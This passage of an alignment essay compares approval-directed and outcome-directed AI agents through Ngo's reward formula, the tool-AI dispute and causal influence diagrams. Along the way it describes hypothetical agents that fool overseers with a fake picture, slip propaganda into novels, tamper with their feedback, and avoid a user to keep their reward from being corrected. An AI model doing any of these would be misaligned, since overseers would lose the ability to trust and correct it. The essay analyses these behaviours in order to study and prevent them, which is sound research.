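The other five players in each tournament were weakened versions of a search-based chess engine. Almost all of the network's moves were still legal, so its knowledge of how the pieces move generalized to new positions. Its judgment of which move is best generalized less well. The engines calculate afresh in every position, so unfamiliar starting positions affect their play little. On Lichess, the network did about as well at Chess960 as at ordinary chess. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that this is because its human opponents also rely on patterns and memorized openings.

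The Chess960 result looks like a milder version of the lentils example. Horde is harder to interpret because it changes the aim of the game as well as the starting position. The ordinary Stockfish engine searches ahead but can't play Horde at all, so the researchers had to use a version with the new rules built in. Similarly, a robot with a perfect model of cooking would mispredict the cook's ratings if she took up a new diet without telling it. A model of outcomes helps a predictor stay accurate when the results of actions change, but not when the overseer's preferences change.

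### From chess engines to human raters

The closest thing to an approval predictor in wide use is a reward model, a network trained to predict people's ratings of a chatbot's replies. The results from games may not tell us what reward models contain. Stockfish rates a move entirely by the positions it could lead to, whereas a person rating a reply may judge it by its tone, length or apparent confidence, all of which a predictor can detect from the text.

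In the shopping study by Liang and colleagues, customers' satisfaction with one chatbot had no significant correlation with how their purchases turned out, so knowing the result of every purchase would have helped little in predicting their immediate ratings. It would probably have been more useful to know what the chatbot had led each customer to expect, which a predictor could learn from the conversation without knowing anything about the products.

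The researchers designed their simulated hindsight so that a forecast came before the score and the score depended on it. A reward model that writes out consequences without being designed to might base its score on other things, so that the forecast has no effect. Changing the written forecast and checking whether the score changes would show whether the score depends on it.

Researchers could apply the methods from the chess studies to a reward model. They could write pairs of replies that differ only in a detail that decides how the advice turns out, such as whether the recommended television really has an 8K screen. A probe would show whether the reward model's activity contains information about the likely result, and swapping that activity between the two replies would show whether the score depends on it. Testing whether accuracy also depends on this information would require removing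 it and comparing the errors on familiar products with those on new ones. If the scores stayed accurate for familiar products but became much less accurate for new ones, the reward model would be using a shortcut for familiar products and a forecast for new ones.

A predictor with no model of outcomes can stay accurate in one other way, by asking the overseer. If the robot compares each evening with the ones it remembers and calls the cook whenever none match, it will call her about the lentils one evening in a hundred, and her answer will supply the forecast it can't make. But the robot has to notice that something is different. If it recognizes only the packet, it will soak the lentils without calling. And in work where almost every situation is new, it would call her constantly.

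## Is choosing the most approved action the same as choosing the best outcome?

In his 2020 argument against myopic training, Richard Ngo argues mathematically for step (4), the claim that taking the top-scored action is selecting by consequences. He pointed out that any way of scoring actions is the optimal action-value function of some reward. An agent that always takes the most approved action therefore behaves exactly like an agent that maximizes that reward over the long run.

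Ngo began by supposing that a reward R captures everything the designers want and that the overseer scores actions perfectly. One agent trains on R in the ordinary way, so each action gets credit for the rewards that follow it. Another trains myopically, with an overseer who rates each action at Q\*, its long-run value under R if the agent acts perfectly afterwards. Both agents do well by finding the action with the highest Q\*. If planning a route to a distant reward helps the ordinary agent do this, it helps the myopic agent just as much, because the overseer's rating depends on where the route leads. Training therefore favours the same behaviour and the same kinds of thinking in both agents.

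### From approval to reward

The argument also covers overseers who are far from perfect. Ngo writes M(*s*, *a*) for the approval an overseer gives action *a* in situation *s*, and looks for a reward that has M as its optimal action-value function. Optimal action values satisfy the Bellman equation, in which the value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action available next:

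Q\*(*s*, *a*) = R(*s*, *a*, *s′*) + γ · max Q\*(*s′*, *a′*)

Here *s′* is the situation that follows, and the maximum is over the actions *a′* available there. Putting M in place of Q\* and rearranging gives Ngo's formula:

R(*s*, *a*, *s′*) = M(*s*, *a*) − γ · max M(*s′*, *a′*)

So the reward for an action is its approval minus the discounted approval of the best next action. *The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) proves a version for worlds with chance, where the discounted approval is averaged over the situations that might follow. The proof relies on the Bellman equation having only one solution when γ is below 1. M satisfies the equation for this reward, so M must be its optimal action-value function. A theorem in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) also implies that M determines R, except that a designer can shift reward between the possible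 next situations as long as the average stays the same.

Suppose an agent has picked some sour berries that will ripen in storage. It can eat them now or store them. Once it has stored them, it can eat them ripe or wait until they rot. Eating and rotting both end the task, so those actions have no later approval to subtract. With γ at 0.9, the formula gives:

| Situation | Action | Approval | Reward from the formula |
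| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Just picked | Store | 9 | 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0 |
| Just picked | Eat now | 4 | 4 |
| Stored | Eat | 10 | 10 |
| Stored | Wait | 0 | 0 |

The agent trained on approval stores the berries, because 9 is more than 4. The agent trained on long-run reward also stores them, because storing is worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 and eating now is worth 4. Both then eat the ripe berries.

These rewards look like the preferences of an ordinary outcome-directed agent. A ripe meal is worth 10, a sour one is worth 4, and storing has no value of its own. If every set of approvals converted into rewards like these, Ngo would have established step (4).

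### Random scores

Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, replied that the argument proves too much. He imagined giving each action a random score the first time the agent considers it, and keeping that score from then on. Ngo's formula works on these scores as well. Suppose the scores are 2 for storing, 7 for eating now, 1 for eating later and 6 for waiting. The reward for storing is then 2 − 0.9 × 6 = −3.4, and the other three rewards are 7, 1 and 6. Both agents eat the berries at once. If either found berries already in the store, it would leave them to rot. The agent with random scores is therefore a long-run maximizer too, although nobody chose the scores with an outcome in mind.

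Turner concluded that an argument about maximizing approval has to use specific facts about how the overseer arrives at that approval. He held that most rewards favour gaining power, because power is useful for most aims. But he objected to inferring that an agent that maximizes approval would probably seek power just because it also maximizes some reward. The same inference would apply to an agent that maximizes random scores, and Turner took it as obvious that such an agent wouldn't seek power. Every way of behaving is optimal for some reward, and most don't involve seeking power.

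Turner points out that outcome-based rewards can't reproduce every set of approvals. They can for the random agent, which could be described as having peculiar goals, such as preferring rotten berries to ripe ones, because its four actions have four different results and each reward can be assigned to a result. They fail when two actions have the same result but different approvals. Suppose the agent can reach the store by the road or through a neighbour's garden. Both routes take the same time, and crossing the garden leaves no trace. The overseer approves the road at 9 and the garden at 5. The formula gives rewards of 9 − 9 = 0 for the road and 5 − 9 = −4 for the garden, so the agent is penalized for the act of crossing. If rewards could depend only on the resulting situation, both routes would get the same reward. They also lead to the same future, so they would have the same long-run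 value and couldn't score 9 and 5.

One could avoid this problem by counting the agent's history as part of the outcome, so that "berries stored by way of the garden" and "berries stored by way of the road" are different outcomes. Rewards for outcomes could then reproduce these scores too. But every action would have its own outcome, so describing an agent as choosing by outcomes would no longer distinguish it from other agents.

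The formula therefore can't establish step (4) without step (1). If the overseer's approval depends only on expected consequences, the most approved action is the one whose expected outcome the overseer considers best. But if the overseer also dislikes certain acts in themselves, as people dislike firing even a fake gun at someone, the most approved action may have a worse outcome than another available action.

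### When the store floods

Even when approval depends only on consequences, we can't tell from an agent's behaviour what it is pursuing, because many different rewards produce the same behaviour. For example, the agent could be rewarded with the optimal advantage, which Knox and colleagues studied. Here, that is each action's approval minus the highest approval in the same situation, which gives 0 for storing the berries, −5 for eating them now, 0 for eating them later and −10 for waiting. An agent that maximizes these rewards also stores the berries and eats them later, but its rewards only penalize departures from what the overseer likes best.

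Now suppose the store floods and anything left there is lost. An agent that knows this and has the original rewards eats the berries at once, because eating is worth 4 and storing is now worth 0. An agent with the penalties still puts the berries in the flooded store, because storing has no penalty and eating now has a penalty of 5. An approval-directed agent loses the berries if it relies on the old scores, but eats them if it predicts what an overseer who knew about the flood would say.

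Knox and Stone observed a similar difference when people trained simulated robots to find water on a small grid, in the version of the task that continued after a robot reached the goal. Knox and Stone then blocked the route and tested the robots that had learned it. With γ at 0.99, 9 of 19 robots found another way to the water. Only 1 of 14 did with γ at 0.9, and none did with lower values. The groups were small, but the result fits their view that an immediate signal can teach an agent what to do at each step without teaching it the purpose of the task.

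### Why convert approval at all?

Rohin Shah accepted that perfect approval can be turned into perfect reward, at least when there are few enough actions to check them all. But he saw no reason to do it, because an overseer who approves of storing berries has already worked out that storing leads to a good meal. The formula removes that information from the score, so the agent has to work it out again. Ngo agreed that myopic training would do better than ordinary training on rewards that came straight from the formula. He thought ordinary training would gain an advantage only if the overseer noticed mistakes in earlier ratings and gave extra rewards to correct them.

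Designers also can't skip the conversion and use people's ratings directly as rewards, because ratings that are good guidance as approval can be terrible guidance as reward. Suppose waiting leaves the stored berries as they are and has an approval of 5. An agent that treats approval as reward can wait forever and collect 5 / (1 − 0.9) = 50, compared with 10 for eating. Ngo's formula prevents this by making the reward for waiting 5 − 0.9 × 10 = −4. Knox and Stone found the same problem with real ratings. They used models of 19 people's feedback on the Mountain Car task and trained agents to maximize the undiscounted sum of that feedback. All 19 agents ended up with the worst possible score. In a separate grid experiment, 35 of 42 models of trainers' feedback contained a loop that an agent could repeat forever for net positive reward.

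### Are small errors safer in approval?

Shah defended approval mainly on the grounds that overseers make mistakes. He argued that a small error in a reward can make a catastrophe the best-scoring result, while a small error in approval is unlikely to. Simple rewards tend to favour convergent instrumental subgoals, which are subgoals that help with almost any aim, such as gaining power or avoiding being switched off. For example, an agent rewarded for each berry it collects benefits from seizing land and resisting anyone who tries to stop it, whereas an agent trained on approval benefits from these actions only if the overseer rates them highly.

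Ngo answered with an equally simple approval function: the overseer approves of an action to the extent that they expect it to lead to more berries. If the overseer's forecasts are right, the agent learns to do whatever gets more berries, including seizing land. Shah replied that an overseer who saw the agent trying to take over the world for berries would disapprove. Ngo answered that someone giving rewards could also penalize this behaviour if they were equally able to notice it. He granted that most approval functions might be harmless, but thought this was no help if none of those produced an agent people would want to use.

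Reinforcement learning theory offers one way to test Shah's claim. Suppose "small" means that every score is within some number ε of its true value. Singh and Yee, in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, show that an agent that always takes the highest-scored action then falls short of the best possible long-run reward by at most

2ε / (1 − γ)

If each approval score is within ε of the action's true value, the highest-scoring action's true value is within 2ε of the best, because the error can raise its score by at most ε and lower the best action's score by at most ε. The agent can lose this much at every step, so its total discounted loss is at most 2ε + γ · 2ε + γ² · 2ε + … = 2ε / (1 − γ). When ε is 0.5, the loss is at most 10 if γ is 0.9 and at most 100 if γ is 0.99.

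The same limit applies to the loss from errors in reward. If each reward is within δ of the truth, the agent's estimate of the discounted total for any course of action is off by at most δ / (1 − γ). The agent might overrate the course it chooses and underrate the best one by that much, so it loses at most 2δ / (1 − γ). The loss can reach the limit with either kind of error. For example, an agent might choose forever between the same two options, one of which gives 1 more reward than the other. If approval or reward is 0.5 too high for the worse option and 0.5 too low for the better one, the options look equal. If the agent then always picks the worse option, it loses 1 at every step, for a discounted total of 10 when γ is 0.9.

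By this measure, approval is no safer than reward. It may even be harder to get right, because a single approval has to sum up everything that follows the action. Xu shows that errors of δ in the rewards can shift an action's long-run value by up to δ / (1 − γ), which is 5 when δ is 0.5 and γ is 0.9. Errors of 0.5 in approval, by contrast, change the rewards given by Ngo's formula by at most 1.9 × 0.5 = 0.95.

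What counts as small also depends on the scale. On the scale that keeps Arthur off Christiano's bridge, a safe crossing gets 1, staying put gets about 0.999 and driving has an expected rating of 0.99. If Arthur overrates driving by 0.005 and underrates staying put by 0.005, it drives onto the bridge. The limit still holds, but a loss of 0.01 on this scale is about ten times what Hugh gains from a safe crossing compared with staying put. Singh and Yee similarly warn that a small loss doesn't always mean the agent nearly succeeded. When γ is 0.9, a meal worth 10 that is fifty steps away has a discounted value of only about 0.05, so an agent can never reach it and still lose almost no discounted value.

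Small errors can also change an agent's behaviour completely when two actions are nearly tied. Xu proves that if two actions are equally good under some reward, an arbitrarily small change to the reward can make either the only best choice. If the berry agent's overseer forgets to mark down the garden route, both routes score 9, and an error of 0.01 can send the agent through the garden every time. This sensitivity affects approval and reward equally. According to Xu, it helps explain why a language model rewarded only for correct answers may find one by a shortcut and then make up the reasoning.

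### Where the errors fall

The errors Shah had in mind aren't small in Singh and Yee's sense, so the limit doesn't cover them. A reward that counts only berries leaves out just one thing, but it is wrong by an enormous amount wherever collecting them hurts someone. It matters more whether a large error in one place affects what the agent does elsewhere.

Suppose the berry agent can also walk to a hut. The overseer gives the walk a score of 1. No action in the hut deserves more than 0, but one gets 100 by mistake. If the mistake is in a reward, the walk is worth 1 + 0.9 × 100 = 91, so the agent goes to the hut instead of storing the berries. Even twenty steps away, the mistaken reward is worth about 12, which is more than the 9 for storing. If the mistake is in an approval, the walk still scores 1 and the agent stores the berries. It would take the wrongly scored action only if it were already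 in the hut.

Ngo's formula could reproduce the safer behaviour by giving the walk a reward of 1 − 0.9 × 100 = −89, so the two kinds of training are still mathematically equivalent. But a designer writing rewards by hand would have no reason to choose −89 without knowing about the mistake in the hut.

So Shah's claim holds for isolated errors, but an overseer's errors may be connected. If the overseer believes the hut contains something worth 100, they will also give the walk there an approval of about 91, and the agent will go. Turner similarly said that dangerous behaviour would require many more or less independent judgments to fit together. Ngo argued that these judgments are not independent, because the overseer asks the same question about every action. He also rejected counting how many situations an error affects, since a small flaw in how the overseer decides what to approve can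 affect all of them.

Abram Demski, another alignment researcher in the discussion, agreed with Ngo that you can't tell much about a system from whether it adds up several rewards or uses only one, because a far-sighted reasoner can supply the scores for a short-sighted learner. He also agreed with Shah that a useful notion of myopic training should guarantee that small errors in the scores don't lead to huge errors in the results. Whether training can guarantee this depends on how the errors arise. Demski considered an idealized, trustworthy overseer that answers a question by breaking it into many smaller ones. He thought independent random errors in its answers would be fine, but a wrong conclusion about human values that fed into many other answers would be as dangerous as an error in an ordinary reward. He wasn't sure how to build this distinction into a definition.

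The hut also shows what happens if an agent can interfere with its own feedback, a case Ngo explicitly excluded from the equivalence. If the agent can raise its own score in the hut, an agent trained on long-run reward has a reason to go there, but a myopic one doesn't. Ngo thought this mattered little in practice, because an agent would be very unlikely to discover by accident how to tamper with its training. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020), which Ngo co-wrote, studies agents that can influence all of their feedback. In its method, the overseer rates a separately chosen action instead of the one the agent takes, so the action taken can't raise its own rating by corrupting the feedback. For a natural class of ways to corrupt the feedback, the paper proves that the agent's incentives stay correct both during training and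 at its end. Like Christiano's argument about actions X and Y, the method needs an overseer who can rate actions the agent doesn't take.

### The novelist and the overseer

Ngo also argued that an overseer who rates actions in advance can still be manipulated. In his example, an agent learns to write bestselling novels by getting approval for one paragraph at a time, on the assumption that nobody can manipulate a reader in a single paragraph. The agent plans a good novel that also contains a lot of pro-AI propaganda. To judge the first paragraph, the overseer has to predict the rest of the book, including the propaganda. Predicting the propaganda sways them slightly, so they give the paragraph a slightly higher score. Training then reinforces the kind of planning that led to the propaganda.

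An overseer might predict that the book will contain propaganda without imagining what it says. Ngo answered that the overseer then couldn't tell whether the propaganda helped sell the book. An overseer who can't foresee that much detail also can't give the agent credit for plans that depend on such details, like the one for the rocket's nuts and bolts. Ngo thought that engineering usually depends more on exact details than persuasion does, so an overseer who could foresee enough to supervise the building of a rocket could probably also foresee the propaganda clearly enough to fall for it. He thought it possible but unlikely that some level of detail would be enough to supervise the rocket but not enough for the propaganda to persuade the overseer.

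Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, pointed out an exception. If training scores the agent by how closely its output matches what the overseer would have produced, the overseer never has to judge what the agent's plan would lead to. Ngo called this reasonable but doubted that such agents could compete with those trained in other ways.

The example depends on an overseer being persuaded by their own vivid forecast without noticing. An overseer with a good assistant might notice. The MONA experiments didn't test this, because the approval they used was too crude. Still, the example shows that advance rating protects an overseer only from consequences that can't influence them until they see them. If they can imagine a consequence in enough detail to judge it, that may influence them before the consequence happens.

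### What both sides accept

Ngo and Shah agreed that myopic training doesn't by itself produce an agent that ignores the long run. Shah called this the key point of Ngo's argument, but still thought the training useful because of its effect on errors. Ngo expected that ordinary training could produce whatever kind of thinking people want from approval-directed agents at least as well as myopic training could. Hubinger, who wanted agents that think myopically, also found it plausible that non-myopic training could produce them.

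The berry example shows why myopic training isn't enough. An agent that stores the berries because it predicts the overseer's approval gets a score of 9, and so does an agent that stores them because it wants the meal. As long as both choose the same actions, they get the same scores, so training on those scores can't select one over the other.

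## Does forecasting consequences differ in kind from selecting actions by them?

One agent stores berries because it predicts approval, and another stores them because it wants to eat them later. Both may forecast that the stored berries will ripen. According to step (4) of the objection, taking the top-scored action under such a forecast is selecting by consequences, so there is no real difference between the two agents.

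One reason to think that forecasting and selecting differ in kind is that only a forecast can be wrong about the facts. If the kitchen robot forecasts a good dinner from soaked beans and the dinner is bad, the forecast was wrong and the robot should correct it. A choice rule only determines what the robot does with its forecasts. Three robots could all forecast a dinner worth 10 if the beans are soaked and 2 if they aren't, and still act differently. A robot built to make good dinners would soak the beans, one built to spoil dinners would leave them in the packet, and one built to display forecasts would just print the two numbers on a screen.

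### Google Maps and the tool AI dispute

An earlier dispute concerned the same distinction. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticized the Singularity Institute (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) for assuming that advanced AI would have to be an agent. His argument, reprinted as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, starts with the example of Google Maps, which scores routes by things like distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. The driver can follow that route, ignore it or change the settings. Karnofsky called such a program a tool and saw no reason to expect it to trick its user. He granted that one could fit a utility function to its behaviour, but said that this is true of any behaviour. Turner later made a similar point about random approval scores.

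In Karnofsky's account, a tool and an agent both begin by calculating which action would maximize some parameter P, given a fixed body of data. The tool then summarizes the calculation for its user, including the likely intermediate outcomes and the other actions that scored well, while the agent carries out the action. Karnofsky thought that programmers could separate the calculation from what follows it in almost all existing software, and probably in advanced AI as well. If a tool needed more data, it would report what to collect and why, and people would decide whether to collect it.

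Christiano's Arthur is an agent by this definition, because nobody has to read its calculation before it acts. Karnofsky's distinction shows that a program can forecast without choosing, but Arthur does choose. Anyone who thinks Arthur differs from an outcome-directed agent has to point to a difference in P.

Yudkowsky replied for the institute that summarizing a plan is harder than it sounds. A route on a map needs little explanation. But if a chess program's reason for a move is a tree of billions of continuations, or a medical program recommends a DNA sequence whose effects no human can check, the program has to select one explanation out of many. If it selects by how closely the user's beliefs will match the facts afterwards, it is forecasting the consequences of its words and choosing the words by those consequences. In an example Yudkowsky adapted from a commenter, a patient asks for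 the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the program answers that death is certain and near. The patient despairs and commits suicide, which makes the prediction accurate and ends the disease at no cost. If the program instead scored explanations by how good the result is, it might say something false because acting on it would turn out well.

A commenter on Karnofsky's argument pointed out that it is ambiguous whether the program forecasts what would happen if people carried out an action or what would happen if the program recommended it. The first forecast leaves out the recommendation's effect on the person reading it, so a message doesn't score better because it frightens the reader. The second includes such effects, and a program that chooses its messages by them is an agent whose actions are messages. Arthur's prediction is closer to the first kind, because he predicts what Hugh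 would say about an action rather than what Hugh will say once Arthur has taken it.

Other commenters doubted that the distinction would matter for long, because anyone with a tool could easily turn it into an agent. One wrote a mock program that works out how to bring about peace on earth and then prompts the user to press Enter. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, a later essay on the dispute, notes that even a system that only answers questions might change the world to make the answers easier to find. The system would then be changing the facts to suit its forecasts, and forecasts would no longer be clearly distinct from rules for choosing actions.

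### How a forecast inside a score steers the choice

The case against a difference in kind is that Arthur, unlike Google Maps, takes the top-scored action, so anything that changes the scores, including a forecast, can change what Arthur does. Suppose Hugh rates actions purely by their expected consequences. If he becomes more confident that soaking leads to a good dinner, his rating for soaking goes up, and Arthur becomes more likely to soak. This is true even if the forecast only informs Arthur's estimate of Hugh's opinion, because Arthur chooses actions by that estimate.

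This is correct, and it means that an approval-directed agent with such an overseer does select actions by a forecast of consequences. But that description fits both an agent that changes its choice when the consequences change and one that changes its choice when the overseer's opinion of the consequences changes. The consequences and the overseer's opinion ordinarily change together, so telling the two agents apart takes an experiment, or at least a thought experiment.

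### Moving the cheese

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, give a small example that suits the purpose. A mouse stands in the middle of three squares and can go left or right. There is ice on the floor, so it ends up where it meant to go only 75% of the time and slips the opposite way otherwise. The cheese is on the right with a probability of 0.9 and on the left with a probability of 0.1. The chance of getting it is

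right: 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

left: 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.30

so the mouse goes right. If someone reverses the probabilities and the mouse has a chance to learn this, it goes left.

Kenton and colleagues propose defining an agent by this kind of change, as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A rock that blocks a pipe isn't an agent, however well it stops the water, because it wouldn't change if the pipe got wider. The definition suits step (4) because it depends on whether the system would have acted differently if the results had been different, regardless of whether the results were good.

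We can replace the mouse with a robot that fetches cheese for its overseer, who rates each direction by the chance of getting cheese. Both know the original probabilities, so the ratings are 0.70 for right and 0.30 for left. The test changes either the cheese's position or the overseer's beliefs about it, while the robot knows everything.

| What changes | Outcome-directed robot | Approval-directed robot |
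| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | Right | Right |
| The cheese moves, and only the robot knows | Left | Right |
| The overseer wrongly believes the cheese has moved | Right | Left |
| The cheese moves, and both know | Left | Left |

The robots differ in the two middle rows. The approval-directed robot forecasts the cheese's location very accurately, but moving the cheese doesn't affect its choice until the overseer finds out. This result depends on using foresight approval, as in the oven example. Under hindsight approval, the robot would go wherever the cheese was.

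The approval-directed robot is still an agent by Kenton and colleagues' definition, because it would adapt if the overseer began to rate the two directions differently. It would not adapt if only the effect of its actions on the cheese changed.

### Three designs as diagrams

Another test uses a system's structure rather than its behaviour. A causal influence diagram represents a decision with a square for the agent's choice, a diamond for the score it maximizes and circles for everything else. Solid arrows show what affects what, and dotted arrows show what the agent knows when it decides. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses these diagrams to define an instrumental control incentive, which an agent has when controlling something is a means to a higher score.

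Take some variable X, such as whether the robot gets the cheese. Let the robot take its best action, but give X the value it would have had if the robot had taken some other action *d*. The robot has an instrumental control incentive on X if, however it chooses among its best policies,

E[score, with X as it would be under *d*] ≠ E[score]

If the robot is scored on whether it gets the cheese, its best action is to go right, for an expected score of 0.70. If it went right but got the cheese only as often as it would by going left, its expected score would be 0.30. Because the two scores differ, the robot has an incentive to control whether it gets the cheese.

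The diagram alone can rule out such incentives. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if some chain of arrows runs from the decision through X to the score. Otherwise, either the agent can't change X because no chain runs from the decision to X, or changing X wouldn't affect the score because no chain runs from X to the score.

Here are the chains of arrows for three designs of the robot:

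- Score on the outcome: action → cheese → score.
- Hindsight approval: action → cheese → what the overseer sees → rating. Another arrow runs directly from the action to what the overseer sees.
- Foresight approval: action → rating, with another arrow to the rating from the overseer's present opinions. The action also affects the cheese, but no arrow leads from the cheese to the rating.

Under the path condition, the robot can have an incentive to control the cheese in the first two designs, but not under foresight approval. With hindsight approval, it may also have an incentive to control what the overseer sees. To see how the robot's behaviour differs, suppose it can also hold up a picture of cheese, which would fool the overseer 95% of the time.

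| Action | Score on the outcome | Hindsight approval | Foresight approval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Go right | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Go left | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Hold up the picture | 0 | 0.95 | 0 |

Only the robot with hindsight approval holds up the picture. An overseer who considers the plan in advance and knows it involves a picture rates the plan 0.

The test ignores side effects, even ones that every optimal policy produces, as Everitt and colleagues say explicitly. In the foresight design, the robot fetches cheese 70% of the time because the overseer's opinions favour actions that lead to cheese, but by the definition the cheese is a side effect. Everitt and colleagues also distinguish wanting to control something from being able to. The robot would get higher ratings from a more easily pleased overseer, but the overseer's present opinions are already settled when it acts,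 so the robot has no incentive to change them with this action. This holds only if the robot maximizes the rating of one action at a time. If it maximized the sum of today's and tomorrow's ratings, today's action could affect tomorrow's rating by changing tomorrow's opinions.

### What the diagrams can miss

Everitt and colleagues suggest redesigning a system that recommends posts to a user, in a way much like foresight approval. A system that maximizes clicks has an incentive to change its user's opinions, perhaps with posts that stir up strong emotions, because a more emotional user may be easier to predict. They propose instead scoring the system by the clicks that a separate model of the original user predicts. The incentive to change the user's opinions then disappears from the diagram. They add that the model must predict what the original user would click on, without including the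 effect of earlier posts. One way to do this is to train the model to predict how many clicks each post would get if it were the only one offered.

Kenton and colleagues show what happens when that condition fails. Designers commonly train the model on ordinary click records, which reflect how users changed in response to what they saw. A change in how people react to posts then changes the model's predictions, which changes what the system recommends. The system is adapting to how it influences people, although the original diagram shows no such incentive. Kenton and colleagues reveal the problem by adding a second layer to the diagram, which shows how the rules that govern each variable depend on one another. An approval predictor could have the same problem. If it learns from overseers whom earlier actions have already flattered or misled, its predictions will include the effects of that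 influence, even though the overseers rated each action individually and before it was taken.

Kenton and colleagues also discuss a doubt that Christiano raised privately in 2019, which bears directly on step (4). It concerns a common reinforcement learning design in which a critic predicts the reward for each action and an actor takes the action with the highest predicted reward. The critic is rewarded only for accuracy, and the actor only for following the critic. If the diagram shows the critic as the only agent, no chain of arrows runs from its prediction through the world to its accuracy score, so by the path condition it has no incentive to influence the world. Yet the critic and actor together plainly do try to influence it. Kenton and colleagues accept this and conclude that the diagram was wrong. Their method identifies the actor as a second agent, and a simpler diagram that treats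 the whole system as one agent shows the expected incentives.

An approval-directed agent has a predictor that scores actions and a rule that takes the top-scored one, much like an actor-critic agent pursuing reward. Separating prediction from selection therefore doesn't distinguish the two. The difference depends on whether the overseer rates an action before or after seeing its results, because the predictor is meant to match that rating.

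Even so, any conclusion drawn from a diagram depends on its arrows being right. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) points out that a diagram can show that an agent lacks an incentive but never that it has one, because an arrow means only that one variable may affect another. Diagrams also don't show how strong an incentive is.

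### Judging plans by present standards

Abram Demski had already described the same structure without diagrams in *Stable Pointers to Value II* (2018). Demski begins with ordinary reinforcement learners, which predict the reward they will receive and take the actions that maximize it. They have an incentive to hack whatever supplies the reward, which Demski calls the easy problem of wireheading. An observation-utility agent avoids this by judging plans with its current utility function, instead of predicting what that function will output later. A plan to rewrite the function so that it gives every situation the top score would get a low score from the current function, because the agent would stop doing anything useful.

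Demski suggested that approval direction does the same thing with a person in place of the function. An agent that maximizes a person's later evaluation has a reason to deceive or brainwash them, which Demski calls the hard problem of wireheading. An approval-directed agent instead relies on the person's current evaluation of the plan. Someone who hasn't been brainwashed will normally give a low rating to a plan to brainwash them, even if they would be delighted afterwards.

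The parallel also shows what step (4) gets wrong. Both agents in each pair may make the same forecast, including that the brainwashed person will be pleased. This forecast counts in favour of the plan for the agent that maximizes later evaluations, but for the approval-directed agent it is part of what the present person objects to.

An agent that judges the future by its current reward function can have an incentive to protect that function from correction, as Everitt and colleagues show in their work on reward tampering. In a small grid game, an agent should move diamonds to a goal area, but its reward function wrongly rewards rocks. A user will correct the function if the agent visits, and the agent can also change the function itself. An ordinary reinforcement learner makes both rocks and diamonds rewarding and collects both. An agent that judges the future by its current function, and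 expects its later self to obey whatever function it has then, has no reason to corrupt the function, but it avoids the user to prevent a correction and collects rocks. If the agent instead plans as if its later self would keep the current function, it has no reason to avoid the user. It lets the user correct the function and ends up collecting diamonds.

An overseer has an advantage over a reward function here, because a person can have opinions about being corrected. Hugh might well disapprove of a plan to stop him from changing his mind. But if he is sure he is right, an approval-directed agent that judges plans by his present opinions may help keep him from changing his mind.

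### Pride and the imagined overseer

Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher who studies how AI might work if it resembled the brain, took up Demski's parallel in 2026. He doesn't think Christiano's proposals for building approval-directed agents would work well, but he wanted to save the idea behind them. He pointed to two difficulties Demski had raised. First, a person can't inspect every plan an AI considers, since even a human considers several plans a second and a useful AI might need billions or trillions of evaluations. The agent therefore needs a learned substitute for the overseer, and the substitute may be wrong. Second, the substitute's knowledge limits the agent. If an AI is inventing a technology nobody has thought of, it will consider ideas that mean nothing to its overseer, so imagining the overseer's opinion of them won't help it choose.

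Byrnes argued that people nevertheless do something like this when they act out of pride. In his example, Alex is proud of being honest because he greatly admires Hugh, who values honesty. Alex would love to have Hugh's approval and could get it by tricking Hugh into thinking he is honest. But as Alex considers the trick, he imagines that Hugh would be appalled by the plan itself. Alex then feels bad about the plan and is less likely to carry it out. Byrnes attributes this feeling to "Approval Reward", which he proposes is part of the brain's innate reward system.

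Alex therefore forecasts that Hugh would be impressed, and he wants to impress Hugh, but the forecast doesn't determine what he does. If he were an outcome-directed agent whose goal was Hugh's future approval, the trick would look like a good plan. Byrnes stressed that this kind of motivation differs from planning to maximize future approval or status, even though it grows out of a lifetime of receiving approval. Byrnes also allowed that Alex might still go through with the trick if other reasons outweighed the bad feeling.

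In the discussion that followed, one commenter thought that people suffer from the second of Demski's difficulties too. Very able people often go into mathematics, where others can check their work, rather than philosophy or long-term strategy, where they can't. If they do this because others' ability to judge limits what people do, the human example doesn't prove that the difficulty can be solved. The commenter also couldn't think of anyone in philosophy or strategy whose main motive was the imagined approval of a historical or fictional figure, and thought people in those fields mostly wanted approval from living people. If imagined approval drifts away from what is really good, nothing corrects it, because a dead or fictional Hugh can't tell Alex that he has misunderstood, as a living one could.

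Byrnes answered that he was interested in what brains can do, not in what people mainly do. If a few people sometimes act this way, a mechanism for it must exist, and engineers might learn from it. He said he had no plan for building a safe AI from it. This caution seems right, because his account of the brain is a hypothesis and the story of Alex comes from everyday experience rather than an experiment. The example makes it plausible that a capable mind can judge a plan by someone's imagined present opinion while knowing that their later opinion would be different. It gives no reason to expect that the imagined present opinion will usually determine what the mind does, and the worry about drift applies to any approval predictor that nobody checks against the overseer.

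### Spoiling the cheese

Outcome devaluation is psychologists' standard test of whether an animal's action depends on the result the animal expects. The test came into use in the 1980s, according to *Place vs. Response Learning*, a review of maze research. Bouton (2021) explains how it works in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*.

Rats learn to press a lever for food pellets. Then, away from the lever, the experimenter gives one group pellets followed by an injection that makes them sick, so that they come to dislike the pellets. A comparison group gets the same pellets and injections on separate days and still likes the pellets. Both groups then get the lever back, but pressing it no longer produces pellets. The experimenter withholds pellets in this test because a rat that got one it disliked would learn from that to stop pressing. If the rats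 that dislike the pellets press less than the others, they must be using what they know about the lever's result, and psychologists call the action goal-directed. If they press just as much, even though they would refuse the pellets, the action is a habit.

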